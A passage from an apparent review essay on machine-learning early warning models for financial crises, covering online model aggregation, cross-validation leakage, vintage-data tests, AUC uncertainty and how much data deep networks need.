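The test could cover only France, the UK, Germany and Italy, because each country needed an early crisis to train the models on and a later one to predict. A warning counted as correct if it came in the 12 quarters before a crisis, including the last four, which Beutel and colleagues leave out as too late for policy. The table gives each AUC, with the root mean squared error (the square root of the Brier score, so lower is better) in brackets. The figures come from the January 2022 revision.

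| Test | Online aggregation | Best fixed combination, found afterwards | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.98 (0.26) | 0.97 (0.28) | 0.79 (0.36) |
| UK | 0.92 (0.29) | 0.94 (0.29) | 0.66 (0.43) |
| Germany | 0.84 (0.21) | 0.84 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.41) |
| Italy | 0.77 (0.34) | 0.94 (0.28) | 0.70 (0.42) |
| France, data as first published | 0.84 (0.36) | 0.84 (0.32) | 0.54 (0.40) |

In France the estimated probability jumped in the first quarter of 2005, three years before the crisis, and reached 1. It rose again around 2010, ahead of the euro area debt crisis. This second rise counts as a false alarm because the European list does not class that episode as systemic in France. Fouliard and colleagues describe their signal-to-noise ratio (the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio) as high but do not report its value, so the AUC and the squared error have to be used instead.

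These AUCs are not comparable with those in earlier sections because each comes from one country with one crisis, where a single well-timed rise in the predicted probability is enough for a score near 1. A model tested on many countries also has to rank risk across them, for example by giving Spain in 2005 a higher crisis probability than Germany in 1995.

Another reason Italy's result is weaker than it looks is that the country was already under financial stress when the model flagged it. Its crisis began in the second quarter of 2011, but the European list also records financial stress there from early 2008 to late 2011, a period that covers the whole pre-crisis window.

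Equal weights did much worse than online aggregation everywhere, so the gain came from the weighting rather than from averaging as such. In practice, the weighting often amounted to choosing one model:

- In the UK, the warning came from the additive model, which used only the long-term interest rate and the ratio of house prices to rents. Its average loss was about the same as the combination's.
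- In Germany, the dynamic probit carried the warning and had a slightly lower loss than the combination.
- In Italy, nearly all the weight went to one penalised logit, and two single models beat the combination.
- In France, the combination beat all 26 models, and a penalised logit built mainly on housing, credit and investment gave most of the signal.

This is good evidence that the best model differs between countries, but much weaker evidence that it changes over time within a country, since each test contains only one crisis. Fouliard and colleagues do not name the random forest among the models driving a warning in any country, which fits the Bundesbank result better than the case for trees.

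In the 2022 revision, which added Vania Stavrakeva as a fourth author, Fouliard, Howell and colleagues present the method as a general way to test whether any model of crises adds information. They also claim that, given enough time, the combination is guaranteed to outperform every individual model. The guarantee is only that it will eventually do at least as well as the best of them, and in Germany and Italy there was not enough time for that.

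### Learning from outcomes that arrive three years late

Online aggregation was designed for problems such as forecasting electricity demand, where the forecaster sees the outcome soon after each forecast. With an early warning model, the forecaster may have to wait 12 quarters, the same delay that applied to the training labels in the Bundesbank test. Fouliard and colleagues adapted the method to this delay, which weakens the guarantee further.

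The weights for France were based on little data. Forecasts began in the third quarter of 2001, so the first outcome was not available until the third quarter of 2004. When the probability jumped in early 2005, at most three outcomes were available, all calm. By the end of 2007 there were 14, also all calm. The first confirmed pre-crisis quarter became available only in 2008, after the crisis had begun.

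The French warning therefore depended almost entirely on the models themselves and on the starting weights, which Fouliard and colleagues based on how well each model had fitted the crisis of 1991. They point out that calm quarters also help remove models that raise too many alarms, but three quarters cannot have removed much. They do not report a comparison with the starting weights left unchanged, which would show what the updating added.

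Relying on a single early crisis also affects which indicators go into the models. For France, 65 of the 244 series had an AUC above 0.8 for the quarters before the 1991 crisis. Many series that happened to be rising in the late 1980s would pass that test, and five of the penalised logits were built from series chosen this way.

Fouliard and colleagues checked for overfitting with a placebo test. They placed one fake crisis at random in the training years and another in the test years, and found that the method could not predict the second. This suggests that future data did not leak into the predictions, but it does not rule out overfitting, because a model that had memorised the first fake crisis would also fail to predict the second.

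Testing the method on more crises would strengthen the evidence for it. In a companion study, Fouliard, Rey and Stavrakeva report that it also worked on the annual Jordà-Schularick-Taylor data from 1870 to 2017, which is a more demanding test than four countries whose test crises all began between 2007 and 2011.

### Diebold's objections

The econometrician Francis Diebold discussed an early draft of the paper at a Bank for International Settlements meeting in June 2019. In his slides, *Machine Learning and Financial Crises* (Diebold, 2019), he recommended it but raised several problems.

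One objection to combining models by minimising regret is that forecasters usually try to minimise expected loss, whereas regret compares the realised loss with a benchmark chosen afterwards. The method's defenders can answer that the regret bound holds in advance for any sequence of outcomes, while an expected loss requires a probability model that may be wrong. Both points are fair, but a central bank cannot use a regret bound to judge how good its warnings will be, because the quality of the benchmark is unknown until the bank sees whether a crisis occurs.

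Diebold also asked whether the differences in squared error between the aggregation rules were statistically significant. The later revisions do not test this, and the ranking of the rules changed between versions. In the 2019 draft, which tested France on 2003–2009, ridge aggregation had an error of 0.208 and beat the exponentially weighted average, at 0.233. In the revised test on 2001–2019, ridge came last with 0.52. Forecasters who combine models to avoid choosing one still have to choose an aggregation rule.

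Diebold's sharpest criticism was of the data. Statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP and credit for years, so a test on today's figures gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time. Diebold called this "quasi cheating", where the draft had used the term "quasi-real time". He suggested using vintage data (the figures as first published), series that agencies rarely or never revise, or figures old enough that their revised versions were available at the time of the forecast.

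Fouliard and colleagues then ran a vintage test for France. The warning came one quarter later, in the second quarter of 2005, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and the error rose to 0.36. As a probability forecast, the combination was only slightly better than always predicting the true share of pre-crisis quarters, 19 percent, which would have given an error of 0.39. It also gave false alarms, which an earlier version of the paper (Fouliard, Howell and Rey, 2021) dated to 2014 and 2018. A similar test for the UK, shown only as a graph, still gave a warning before the 2007 crisis, but the probability stayed high after the crisis had begun.

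The vintage test is stricter than the main one, but it also tests different models. Long vintage series for credit, housing and GDP were not available, which cut the number of series from 244 to 122. Fouliard and colleagues think this loss explains the lower scores better than data revisions do. They may be right, but the missing series also mean that nobody has tested the indicators behind the main French result on the figures officials had in 2005.

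The change of data also changed the explanation for France's warning, from housing and credit in the main test to short-term interest rates, capital flows and the dollar exchange rate in the vintage test. Fouliard and colleagues say that their method is not a black box, because anyone can see how much each model contributes to a warning. But an official would also have to explain the models themselves, and the country-specific logits contain up to 48 inputs each. If the leading model changes, the reason for the warning changes too, possibly while a policy based on the first reason is still in place.

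In an October blog post, *Machine Learning for Financial Crises*, Diebold (2019) wrote that the French results "largely hold up" on vintage data, which he called very impressive. He warned, however, that knowledge of the future can enter a test even when the data are vintage. For instance, the researchers picked their 26 models long after 2008. In his view, the only fully convincing test is to run the method from now on and build a track record of its forecasts.

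## Why out-of-sample tests disagree

Beutel and colleagues and Bluwstein and colleagues both took care to test their models fairly on data held back from training, but they reached opposite conclusions about the logit. Some of the disagreement comes from which data each team held back, and some from smaller choices about thresholds, labels and benchmarks. A good deal comes from the small number of crises, which gives even a well-run test a wide margin of error.

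### Random folds and recursive forecasts

Recursive forecasting trains a model only on data from before the period it predicts. Random cross-validation assigns country-years to groups called folds at random, regardless of date, and tests the model on each fold once.

Because crises come in waves, random folds cause data leakage, meaning that the model gets information in the test that it would not have in use. In the data of Bluwstein and colleagues, the global financial crisis began in 2008 in 15 of the 17 countries, so a model trained on the run-up in some countries can identify the same years in the others.

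Bluwstein and colleagues measured how strong the leak can be. Averaging credit growth across all countries gives a global indicator that has the same value for every country in a given year. They shuffled these yearly averages at random, so that 1950 might get the figure for 1987, and trained extreme trees on this meaningless indicator alone. The trees reached an AUC of 0.82, as high as the logit with all 12 real indicators, because they could identify each year by its value and had learned from the training data which years had many crises.

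To stop this, Bluwstein and colleagues gave each country the average of all the others, so the figure differs slightly from country to country. Extreme trees scored 0.58 when trained on global credit growth alone in this form, and 0.62 when trained on the global yield curve alone. In principle, a model could still recover the year by combining a country's own credit growth with the average of the rest, but this would be hard for trees because they split on one indicator at a time.

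Leakage can also come through the other indicators, so Bluwstein and colleagues compared four rules for forming the folds.

| Rule for forming the folds | AUC of extreme trees | Leak that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | The other pre-crisis year of the same crisis, and other countries in the same year |
| Both years before a crisis stay together (their main result) | 0.87 | Other countries in the same year |
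| All countries in a year stay together | 0.88 | The year before or after |
| Both rules | 0.77 | Little |

If only one of the rules is applied, the model can still learn about 2008 before the test. Under the year rule, for example, all the 2006 observations can be in the training data while the 2007 observations are in the test data. With both rules, the whole run-up to 2008 is in either the training data or the test data. If it is in the test data, the model has not been trained on a crisis in which global credit mattered so much. If it is in the training data, what the model learns from it is of little use in the test.

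The gap between 0.87 and 0.77 is therefore roughly how much the main result gains from training on the 2008 crisis in other countries. Such training inflates the score of every method, but extreme trees still beat the logit by at least 0.04 under all four rules, so leakage between countries does not explain their lead.

### The argument for cross-validation, and the reply

Bluwstein and colleagues knew about these problems and still used random folds for their main comparison. They argue that a forecasting test contains too few crises to tell models apart. They add that global credit played a different role in 2008 than in earlier crises, and that there are almost no later data for testing a model trained on the 2008 crisis. A central bank that fits a model today has 2008 in its training data, so in that respect cross-validation resembles the bank's position better than a test whose training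 data end in 2006. But the bank needs to predict the next wave of crises, not another country's crisis in a wave it has already seen, so the score of 0.77 is the better guide.

They also report that extreme trees missed almost the same crises in the forecasting test as in cross-validation, though with substantially more false alarms.

Beutel and colleagues reply that cross-validated scores are often closer to the fit on the training data than to performance on new data. They cite the random forest of Alessi and Detken, whose AUC of 0.94 they consider too close to 1 to be realistic. They think this inflation favours complex methods, because a method that memorises a boom gains most when the training data include part of the boom it is tested on.

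Bluwstein and colleagues ran six methods through both tests, which allows a rough check. Moving from cross-validation to forecasting lowered the logit's AUC by 0.033. Extreme trees lost 0.057 and the random forest 0.063, nearly twice as much, as one would expect from the reply. But the support vector machine lost only 0.024, the neural network gained 0.004 and the single decision tree gained 0.029. The tests cover different years, so these changes mix leakage with how hard each period was to predict. They support Beutel and colleagues on averaged trees but not on flexible methods in general. The logit's cross-validation score was also not especially close to its training score. Its AUC was 0.852 on the training data, 0.822 in cross-validation and 0.789 in forecasting.

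The Bundesbank test may have had a milder form of the same leak, which would have hurt the machine learning methods. Beutel and colleagues left no gap around the 12-quarter blocks that they held out to choose each method's settings, so when a boom ran past the edge of a block, the training data contained the rest of it. This favours settings that overfit. For the decision tree with all ten indicators, the search chose a complexity penalty of zero, meaning no pruning, and the tree did badly on new data. Beutel and colleagues say their search was so careful that poor results cannot easily be blamed on the settings. Repeating the search with a gap of a year or two on each side of the block would test this claim.

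### Tuning and scoring on the same data

Leakage can happen even without waves of crises. If a researcher tries many settings and reports the best cross-validated score, that score tends to be too high, because the setting was chosen partly because of chance. An unbiased estimate requires data that were not used to choose the setting.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, showed that misused cross-validation can make noise look predictive. They simulated 2,000 observations with an event rate of 5 percent and 90 predictors of pure noise, so no model could do better than chance. Random forests scored near chance on separate test data and in properly conducted cross-validation. The forests appeared to have skill when the researchers balanced the data by discarding non-events before forming the folds, and also when they tuned the model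 by cross-validation and then reported the best version's score on its own training data.

Balancing the data before splitting it into folds distorts the test results because crises become more common in the test folds than they are in reality. One of the scores was the area under the curve of precision (the share of warnings that are correct) against the hit rate. For a model with no skill, this area equals the share of crises in the test data, so balancing first raises it from 0.05 to about 0.5 even though the model is no better.

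Neunhoeffer and Sternberg re-examined a 2016 article by Muchlinski and colleagues, who had reported that a random forest predicts the outbreak of civil wars much better than logistic regression. Like crisis prediction, the task uses country-year data to predict a rare event, and it compares the same two methods. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg trained the forest on 1945–1989 and tested it on 1990–2000. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.43 with the article's procedure and 0.07 on the later years. They also report that the article's "out-of-sample" predictions were 737 probabilities drawn at random from the in-sample ones. They could find these problems only by comparing the article with its code.

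The main crisis studies avoid the most serious form of this problem. Even Chen and colleagues, who tried 108 combinations of settings for their temporal convolutional network, tested the chosen one on later years.

### The same start date and the opposite result

Cross-validation cannot be the whole explanation, because two recursive tests also disagree. Holopainen and Sarlin (2016), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, compared conventional statistical methods with machine learning, and machine learning did better. Nearest neighbours and neural networks were among the methods that beat the logit, although single decision trees did not. Beutel and colleagues modelled their test on this one, with the same starting point (the third quarter of 2005) and several of the same methods, but in their test the logit beat the machine learning methods.

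Beutel and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. More than 95 percent of the pre-crisis observations in Holopainen and Sarlin's data fall inside the test period, so the first models could not learn from them. In the Bundesbank data, nearly 60 percent were available to train the first model. If only 5 percent of the 171 pre-crisis observations in the Bundesbank data had been available, the first model would have had eight or nine quarters to learn from, about as many as a single crisis provides.

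A logit is especially unreliable with so few crises. With several indicators and one or two crises, some weighted sum of the indicators will probably separate the pre-crisis quarters from the calm ones perfectly. The fit then keeps improving as the coefficients grow without limit, so the estimates become meaningless. Beutel and colleagues mention this danger when they describe the method. Nearest neighbours has no coefficients to estimate, so it still gives an answer, but that answer depends entirely on which crisis came early.

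Beutel and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture, and they did not rerun the methods on Holopainen and Sarlin's data. Their closest check, dropping the 1970s, removed only a sixth of the observations, far less than the difference between the two studies. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it shows that recursive forecasting alone does not make a test fair, because if the first model is trained on almost no crises, the test measures how each method performs with too little data.

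### Smaller choices that move the score

Bluwstein and colleagues compare false alarm rates at a hit rate of 80 percent, using thresholds they set after seeing the outcomes. That is fair for comparing rankings, but a forecaster cannot do it, and the right threshold changes with the training years. For the logit of Beutel and colleagues, it was 8.1 percent when they fitted the model on data up to mid-2005 and 39.2 percent when they fitted it on later data, in which pre-crisis quarters were far more common. A model can therefore rank countries well and still warn at the wrong times.

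**Unknown labels.** Beutel and colleagues left out recent quarters whose outcome was not yet known. Denmark's crisis began in the first quarter of 2008, so from then on its quarters from 2005 and 2006 could be included in the training data as pre-crisis. For a country still calm at that point, the training data could include nothing later than early 2005. The newest training data were therefore nearly all pre-crisis, which may raise the predicted probabilities for the next few years.

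Out-of-sample tests can disagree because some use revised data that officials did not have at the time. If business debt is 100 percent of GDP and statisticians later cut their estimate of GDP by 2 percent, the ratio rises to about 102 percent. Those two points are more than a fifth of the nine-point rise over three years that can help put a country in the red zone of Greenwood and colleagues. Beutel and colleagues call their test only "quasi real-time" because it uses today's figures for past dates. Fouliard and colleagues' test on French data as published at the time suggests that the difference can matter, though losing half their series makes the comparison less clear.

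Beutel and colleagues also scaled every indicator by its average and standard deviation over all periods, including years after the forecast date. This makes no difference to a logit or a tree. It could slightly affect nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, but any improvement was too small for them to outperform the logit.

**Weak benchmarks.** A flexible model's lead over a logit means little if the logit is faulty, as those of Chen and colleagues and of Casabianca and colleagues seem to have been. If a logit does no better than guessing, the setup should be checked for faults before concluding that predicting crises requires a more complex model.

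When Beutel and colleagues switched to the older crisis list by Laeven and Valencia, they changed both the crisis dates and the test period. The new test period ended in 2012, and 68 percent of its observations were pre-crisis, compared with 20 percent in the main test. Models trained on decades when crises were rare gave probabilities that were far too low, and most methods did worse.

### How much 17 crises can show

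Even a test with none of these faults has a margin of error. For the AUC, the usual starting point is a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured AUC and the AUC an unlimited test would give. A is the AUC, m is the number of pre-crisis observations and n is the number of calm ones. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random pre-crisis observations both rank above a random calm one, and Q₂ estimates the chance that a random pre-crisis observation ranks above two random calm ones.

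The temporal convolutional network of Chen and colleagues had an AUC of 0.762 on 17 pre-crisis and 311 calm observations. The three terms in the brackets are 0.18, 0.56 and 24.31, which sum to 25.05. Dividing by 17 × 311 gives a variance of 0.0047, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.069. The 95 percent range for the network's AUC runs from about 0.63 to 0.90.

Nearly all of the error comes from the third term, which grows with n just as the denominator does, so extra calm years hardly reduce the standard error and only more crises can reduce it much. With a million calm years it would still be 0.068.

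The network scored 0.089 higher than the GRU, the next-best model. The GRU's score has a standard error of 0.073. The standard error of the difference depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated, since both models were tested on the same crises and a hard crisis tends to lower both scores. Chen and colleagues do not report this correlation, so the table uses three assumed values.

| Correlation between the two scores | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by its standard error |
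|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 2.0 |

Researchers usually require a ratio of about 2 to call a lead significant, and this ratio reaches that level only if the scores are highly correlated.

The formula also assumes that the crises are independent, which they are not. Chen and colleagues group the crises of recent decades into three waves (1987–1991, 1997–98 and 2007–2009). If the 17 test crises carry only as much information as six independent ones, the standard error rises from 0.069 to 0.115. A lead of 0.09 is weak evidence that one network is better than another.

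Bluwstein and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001 for their cross-validated AUCs, but these measure only how much the average changes when the data are split into different folds, not how much the scores would change with a different set of crises. If each of the 49 usable crises counts as one observation, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.033 for extreme trees. Their lead of 0.048 over the logit is then 1.4 standard errors of the difference if the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.2 if the correlation is 0.8, which is suggestive but not decisive.

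The forecasting test is even weaker. Chen and colleagues count 27 crises in the same database after the Second World War. With that many, the trees' forecasting lead of 0.024 is less than one standard error, even at a correlation of 0.8. Bluwstein and colleagues are right that forecasting tests are too small to separate good models, but the same calculation also weakens their conclusion from cross-validation.

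The Bundesbank result holds up better under this treatment. With all ten indicators, the logit's AUC was 0.33 above the random forest's. Even if the nine test crises count as only nine observations, and assuming no correlation, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors. A difference this large can be detected with fewer crises than a small one. However, eight of the nine crises belonged to one wave, so they may not be nine independent observations.

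Beutel and colleagues used a block bootstrap to account for dependence between observations. They drew blocks of eight consecutive quarters, each including all the countries, until the new dataset was as large as the original. They refitted the models on 1,000 such datasets and counted how often one method beat another. An ordinary bootstrap draws single observations at random, which treats neighbouring quarters as independent and makes the results look too precise. The 182 quarters of data contain only about 23 eight-quarter blocks, which is a more realistic measure of the sample's size than 1,779 observations.

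The 90 percent range for usefulness was 0.48 to 0.73 for the logit and −0.13 to 0.12 for the forest. Drawing blocks from the test period as well as the training data would not help much, because the 2007–08 wave fills so few blocks that the scores would depend mainly on how often those blocks were drawn.

### What a credible test needs

A test that both sides should accept would do the following:

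- Refit the models at each date on earlier data only, and leave out every label that nobody could have known yet.
- Start late enough for the first model to learn from at least a dozen crises, and report the number.
- Choose settings inside the training data, holding out whole blocks of time with a gap around each block.
- Fix the warning threshold before seeing the test outcomes.
- Use first-published figures where they exist.
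- Give the logit the same indicators, lags and care in tuning as its rivals, and compare its AUC with what others have obtained on similar data.
- Repeat the test on a second crisis list, and with the 2007–08 wave left out.
- Report each lead with a range that allows for crises arriving in waves, and train each neural network from many random starting points.
- Publish the code.

Beutel and colleagues come closest, but they don't use first-published data, their test period includes only one large wave of crises, and they leave no gaps between tuning blocks.

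Bluwstein and colleagues have published their data and Beutel and colleagues their code, so anyone could easily run the Bundesbank procedure on the annual data that begin in 1870. If the random forest performed poorly there too, the cause would be how Beutel and colleagues tuned it or how strict the test is. If it performed well, their negative result would probably be due more to their shorter sample or their choice of indicators.

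Settling the general dispute would take a large gap in accuracy. If a flexible model had an AUC of 0.90 and a logit 0.80, the lead would reach two standard errors with about 25 independent test crises, assuming a correlation of 0.5. Such a lead in a recursive test spanning several waves of crises would leave sceptics little reason to doubt that machine learning is more accurate. A lead of 0.05, closer to what tree ensembles have shown so far, would require about 100 crises. The 17 countries in the macrohistory database have together had roughly 0.6 crises a year, so testing live forecasts on 100 crises in those countries would take more than 160 years. With every country on the current Laeven and Valencia list, it would take about 35.

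## How much data a deep model needs

The small number of crises makes tests imprecise and also limits how much a model can learn. Sceptics call deep networks over-parameterised for this task, meaning they have many more adjustable numbers than a few dozen crises can determine. Their claim is hard to prove, because a network's parameters do not all matter equally and "more data" can mean several different things.

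### Counting the parameters

At each step, an LSTM layer computes three gates and a candidate for the memory. Each of these four calculations has h units, and each unit needs a weight for each of the d inputs, a weight for each of the layer's h previous outputs, and a constant:

parameters in one LSTM layer = 4h(d + h + 1)

Chen and colleagues fed five indicators into a layer of 32 units, followed by a layer of 2. The first layer has 4 × 32 × 38 = 4,864 parameters. The second takes the first layer's 32 outputs as inputs, so it has 4 × 2 × 35 = 280. The final logit adds 3, for a total of 5,147.

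The same kind of arithmetic gives the size of their other models, all of which learned from 37 crises.

| Model | Chosen size | Parameters | Parameters per training crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 25 lagged values | 26 | 0.7 |
| Plain network | Layers of 4 and 8 units | 153 | 4 |
| TCN | 4 filters of size 8, three layers | About 430 | 12 |
| GRU | 32 units | About 3,700 | 99 |
| LSTM | Layers of 32 and 2 units | 5,147 | 139 |

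Chen and colleagues allowed at most three layers. Their TCN had a few hundred parameters, and the usual TCN design, with two convolutions in each block, would roughly double that number. Size did not determine the ranking in their study. The TCN came first, while the plain network, the smallest of the four, came last among the networks.

A rule of thumb in medical statistics is that a logistic regression needs ten events per coefficient. Statisticians dispute it, but it gives a sense of scale. By that standard, 37 crises are enough for three or four coefficients, so even the 26-parameter logit is too big, and the LSTM would need more than 51,000 crises. The 164 crises that Laeven and Valencia list worldwide since 1970 would be enough for about 16 parameters.

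A network of this size can easily memorise the crisis labels. Marking which 37 of the 1,150 training observations came before a crisis takes about 230 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 37 items from 1,150). Computers usually store a network weight in 32 bits, so eight of the LSTM's 5,147 weights could hold every label. Many different settings of the weights will therefore fit the training labels perfectly but give different predictions for next year.

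### Why the raw count overstates the problem

Defenders of deep networks answer that nobody lets all 5,147 weights move freely. A penalty on large weights, for example, holds most of them near zero. For a linear model with a squared penalty of strength λ, statisticians can say exactly how much freedom is left:

effective number of parameters = Σ vⱼ / (vⱼ + λ)

Here vⱼ measures how much the training data vary along the j-th independent direction of the inputs. A direction counts as nearly one parameter if the data vary a lot along it, and as almost none if they vary little. If the 25 lagged values in a logit have five directions with v = 10 and twenty with v = 0.1, the 25 coefficients count as about 6.4 parameters when λ = 1. Such a split is plausible because last year's credit growth resembles this year's.

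Early stopping has a similar effect. A network starts with small weights, which keep the tanh function almost linear, so at first it behaves much like a logit. It becomes more nonlinear as training continues, and stopping early keeps it from using most of its capacity.

Weight sharing also helps, but the LSTM formula already includes the reduction in parameters. A network with separate weights for each of the five years would have about 25,700 parameters. Averaging many networks trained from different random starting points helps in the same way as averaging trees, but it can't remove the errors they share because they all learned from the same 37 crises.

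Very large networks can predict well even when they fit the training data perfectly. In many applications, the error on new data rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations, then falls again beyond it. At the peak, only one setting of the weights fits every point, and the fitted curve has to bend sharply to do so. With far more parameters, many settings fit, and training tends to find one with small weights and a smooth curve. In slides for a Bank of Finland event, Gelos cites work in which complex models predict stock returns better than simple ones, but describes a mixed record on crises.

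These replies hold under conditions that crisis data rarely meet. Choosing the strength of the penalty or when to stop training requires held-out crises. Chen and colleagues used 1975–1989 for this, a period with at most ten of the 27 postwar crises they count. With ten crises, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it is hard to tell a well-regularized network from an overfitted one by the validation score.

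A network held to six effective parameters is also about as rigid as a six-variable logit, so it can no longer learn the complex sequences that were the reason for using it. A smooth fit helps only if countries that resemble past pre-crisis countries are heading for a crisis themselves. The replies rebut the claim that 5,147 parameters must overfit 37 crises, but they don't show that a network will find anything in those crises that a logit would miss.

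### Three meanings of "data-rich"

People who say that deep learning needs more data may mean more observations, more independent crises, or more informative inputs. Only more independent crises directly fix the problem above.

Moving from annual to daily data adds observations and nothing else. The 2,499 country-years in the macrohistory database would become about 650,000 trading days, and the number of crises would still be 90. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little the extra rows are worth. If n observations have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about an average as this many independent ones:

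effective number of observations = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A two-year pre-crisis window has about 520 trading days. If conditions on any two of those days have a correlation of 0.9, the 520 days are equivalent to 1.1 independent observations, and at 0.5 to only two. The problem is worse for credit and GDP, which typically come out monthly or quarterly, so a daily series would mostly repeat the last figure.

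Daily data do help with events that develop over days, such as a fall in share prices. Researchers can then collect more events, but often because they have changed the definition of an event. Wang and Zong, in their tests on China's stock market, divided the price index by its highest value over the preceding 12 periods and called it a crisis when the ratio fell far enough below its average:

crisis if ratio ≤ mean − λ × standard deviation

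Researchers have defined currency crises with a pressure index that combines the exchange rate, foreign reserves and interest rates, counting a crisis when the index rises more than λ standard deviations above its average. The researcher picks λ, and a smaller λ produces more crises from the same history. A model trained on crises defined this way may have plenty of examples, but they are market falls, and a banking crisis may be quite different.

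Richer inputs, such as bank accounts or news, can contain signals that national aggregates leave out. But each new input adds at least one parameter, so the crisis model needs more crises to train on, unless the researcher compresses the inputs before fitting it.

### Banks: thousands of events, few surprises

Individual banks fail much more often than banking systems do, so bank-level data are the natural place to look for an advantage from flexible methods. But even bank failures can be scarce. Suss and Treitel (2019), in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, wanted to model British bank failures but found only 21 since 2001, including rescues and forced mergers. They instead used confidential scores that supervisors had given each bank between 2006 and 2012, and counted a score of 8 or more out of 10 as distress. This gave about 1,800 distressed observations out of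 3,181, from 170 banks.

One study compared two logits, a random forest, boosted trees, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine for predicting bank distress a year ahead from 31 indicators. To prevent leakage, it tested each model only on banks and quarters that were both absent from its training data. The random forest had a significantly higher AUC than every other method, while the AUCs of boosted trees, the support vector machine and the plain logit did not differ significantly from one another.

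At a warning threshold of 50 percent, the forest's practical gain over the logit was small. The forest missed 16.7 percent of distressed banks and raised false alarms on 33.6 percent of sound ones, while the logit missed 20.0 percent and raised false alarms on 33.2 percent. At a threshold of 25 percent, the forest missed only 2.2 percent of distressed banks, against 6.7 percent for the logit, but it raised false alarms on 73 percent of sound banks, against 56 percent for the logit.

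These data also contain less information than their size suggests. Suss and Treitel report a correlation of 0.295 between observations in the same quarter, and an average quarter has 122 banks. By the formula above, those 122 banks provide as much information as about 3.3 independent observations, or 86 over the 26 quarters. This understates the information available for comparing banks in the same quarter, but five of the forest's seven most important indicators were national ones, such as average earnings, which have only 26 different values each. The sample has many distressed banks but only one financial crisis, followed by the euro area's troubles.

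A European Banking Authority staff paper, *Predicting bank distress in Europe* (2025), notes that various studies, including Suss and Treitel's, found machine learning superior to traditional methods. Suss and Treitel did not include a neural network in their comparison.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) collected the largest bank-level dataset for *Failing Banks*, with balance sheets for about 37,000 US banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. That would give a deep model enough failures to learn from, but they used a simple regression, refitted each year on past data only. Its predictors were how close a bank was to insolvency, how much it relied on expensive funding such as wholesale borrowing, the combination of the two, the bank's recent growth and age, and national growth and inflation.

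| Forecast horizon | AUC on new data, 1863–1934 | AUC on new data, 1959–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.851 | 0.945 |
| 3 years | 0.810 | 0.869 |
| 5 years | 0.775 | 0.805 |

Correia and colleagues compare this with the 0.65 to 0.75 that credit and asset prices typically achieve for country-level crises, even on the data used to fit the model. In the modern sample, the insolvency measure and the bank's age alone achieved 0.942 at one year, and the other variables in the regression added 0.003. Logits did about as well, and more detailed balance sheet items usually improved the results only slightly.

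Correia and colleagues did not test machine learning, so a network might still do better, though there is little left to gain at one year. There is more room for improvement at the five-year horizon, which is also closer to the lead time that macroprudential policy needs.

Predictions of individual bank failures can also help forecast systemic crises. When Correia and colleagues added up their predictions across banks, the total explained 40 percent of the variation in the national failure rate. This is a promising way around the shortage of crises, since a model can learn from thousands of failures and then forecast a wave of them. However, few countries have bank accounting records going back that far, and there are still few national waves of failures to test the totals against.

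### Market stress and news

Market stress is also more common than banking crises. In Schmitt's study, 38 of the 239 months from 2005 to 2024 were high-stress months. He condensed daily returns for individual US stocks into ten monthly signals, which gave him richer inputs but no additional months. His penalised logit had an AUC of 0.800, ahead of boosted trees at 0.756 and the random forest at 0.727. The forest did worse than a benchmark logit that used only last month's market return and volatility and had an AUC of 0.752.

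With 38 events, these gaps are not conclusive. Schmitt resampled the test period in 12-month blocks and could not rule out that his index was no better than the benchmark. He left deep networks out, arguing that their advantages are clearest for images, speech and text.

Trees did better in Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*. They built indicators of conditions in US Treasury, foreign exchange and money markets and forecast the whole range of possible outcomes. They scored forecasts by quantile loss. For a forecast q of the 90th percentile and an outcome y, the loss is:

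0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.1 × (q − y) if it is below

Quantile loss penalizes underestimating a bad outcome nine times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount. Random forests reduced this loss by up to 27 percent, with the largest gains in forecasts 3 to 12 months ahead. An overview from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) gives an economic reason to expect nonlinear models to help. A shortage of funding can make markets harder to trade in, which in turn makes funding scarcer.

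But Aldasoro and colleagues measured the gain against autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own past, so some of the gain may come from the additional indicators rather than from the trees. Schmitt's comparison avoids this problem because he gave the logit and the trees the same ten signals.

Wang and Zong preferred machine learning models for the Chinese markets because these models were more precise. They also found that the method of labelling crises contributed greatly to precision, so a model may look better partly because the crises are better defined. They mention newer designs such as recurrent networks with attention, whose weights researchers can use to rank indicators. In their review, they warn that complex models perform worse on new data, and that low-frequency data make this problem worse.

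News is the best example of a richer input. Ristolainen, Roukka and Nyberg improved their predictions with headlines they collected. Their topic model condensed the headlines into yearly topic shares and could learn to group words without crisis dates, so only the final step needed crisis labels. Deep learning could fit this split well, with a large network learning to summarise plentiful text and a small logit learning from the few crises. The result shows that the text is useful, but not that a deep network would summarise it better than a topic model does.

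### Pre-trained models and the problem of hindsight

A pre-trained model is a large network that developers train on other data and users apply to a new problem with little or no further fitting. If a researcher keeps the network fixed and fits only a logit on ten of its outputs, the crisis data have to determine 11 parameters, even if the network has billions. The network's total parameter count is then a poor guide to overfitting.

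Pre-trained models exist for tables, time series and text, and they differ in whether their training data covers past crises. TabPFN, a model for small tables, was trained on millions of artificial tables, so its training data contains no record of the 2008 crisis. A time-series model trained on real economic data may have had the 2008 collapse in its training data, and a language model's training data certainly includes accounts of it.

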